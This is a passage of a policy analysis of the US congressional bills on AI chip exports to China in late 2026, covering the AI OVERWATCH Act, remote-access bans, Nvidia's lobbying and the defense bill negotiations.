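The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2. The bill was then mainly about oversight, but by November it had become a ban. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licenses for China and a chance to block them by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A president could veto such a resolution, so Congress might have needed two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale.

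The bill now also dealt, at least in part, with chip rental. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version circulated in November would have permanently banned both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland wrote on 4 December that the approved version had provisions "aimed at preventing" Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. However, the ban on sales was now for at least 18 months instead of permanent.

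It isn't clear whether the approved text still bans remote access outright. "Aimed at preventing" could describe a prohibition, a license requirement or an instruction to BIS to write rules. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between a permanent ban and one of at least 18 months. They may have been comparing the approved text with a later draft than the one Lau and colleagues describe, or the ban may continue after 18 months unless the government lifts it.

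The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three bills Scott cleared. But Dave McCormick, who had introduced its Senate version, backed the remote-access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act, so some of what his bill was meant to do may become law even if the bill does not pass. That language would probably be narrower than the House version of his bill, which could also give BIS power over foreigners' access to American AI models.

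BIS's November rule covers Hopper chips such as the H100 as well as Blackwells. If the final defense bill covers remote access only to Blackwell-class chips, a data center owner could argue in court that Congress considered rental and chose not to restrict the older chips. Clear wording that preserves or confirms the BIS rule would answer that argument and give Nvidia the statutory authorization it asked for.

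### The GAIN AI Act, a year earlier

In 2025, congressional negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. The measure, championed by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips bound for China. According to Eastland, Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's support. Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA* records that President Trump signed the defense bill on 18 December 2025. That same month, he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

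Banks, who is also behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, raised this at the hearing after Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. He told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill and didn't remember calling it detrimental to the United States, though he had done so in front of reporters a year earlier. In its 30 November statement, Nvidia said it has "always supported first and best access" for American and allied customers. Nvidia may have supported the principle and opposed the bill's method, but "always" is hard to reconcile with its lobbying.

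The 2026 measures survived partly because Nvidia had less to lose from one of them, the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia already could not sell Blackwells there, had stopped shipping H200s to China, and had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. President Trump had repeatedly supported the ban, and writing it into law would mainly prevent a president from trading it away in negotiations with Beijing. The remote-access provisions could cost Nvidia more, because foreign clouds buy its chips to serve Chinese customers.

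The Huang scandal also weakened Nvidia's position in Washington. The AI OVERWATCH Act got into the Senate's defense bill before the scandal broke. Banks had secured its inclusion by mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and the New York Times published its first story about Alice Huang on 29 October. But Lau and colleagues report that Huang's reinstatement added momentum to the push for chip restrictions. The scandal may well explain why nobody managed to remove the three bills in the final negotiations, as Nvidia had done with the GAIN AI Act. By the end of November both House leaders, the Republican Mike Johnson and the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions.

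### The case for a defense bill without them

A former congressman argued against all three measures in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (17 November 2026). In 1998 he had voted for a defense act that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. The act was meant to protect American technology from China, but foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts, which customers could buy without US approval. He feared that buyers of AI systems would likewise avoid American chips if the chips came with more licensing requirements and untested security mechanisms.

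The comparison fits the Chip Security Act best, because the Act would apply its requirements to chips sold to friendly countries as well as those at risk of diversion. A European hospital group might prefer a chip that doesn't report its location to an American company. The comparison is weaker for a ban on selling Blackwells to China, since China already couldn't buy them and had strong reasons to develop its own chips.

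His main evidence also comes from China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Washington had barred the best Nvidia chips from that market and Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H200, so Huawei's growth there doesn't show that customers in Brazil or Germany were leaving Nvidia because of American rules.

The satellite case offers a better argument about whether to use a statute at all. Congress did not give the president back the power to loosen the satellite controls until January 2013, more than 14 years after taking it away. BIS can raise its 12 million threshold with a new regulation if chips become faster or the rule proves unworkable. But a number or chip generation written into the defense act would stay there until Congress changed it, unless the act let officials adjust it or included an expiry date.

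### Where the package stood in early December

Congress has passed the defense act every year for half a century, but this one was late and Congress had other disputes over it to settle. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version in a 50 to 46 vote that needed 60 in favour, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Some Democrats still wanted the final bill to cut off money for the war with Iran.

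On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for voting on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text senators would fill in later. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he hoped to use it for government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December, and possibly for the defense act. Thune said negotiators would have to publish the text on the weekend of 5 and 6 December to meet that deadline.

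The final text was still unpublished on 4 December. On 5 December lawmakers were divided over Iran and over provisions for closer military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Either dispute could delay the chip bills. If Congress doesn't pass the package before the session ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce the three bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, supports all three.
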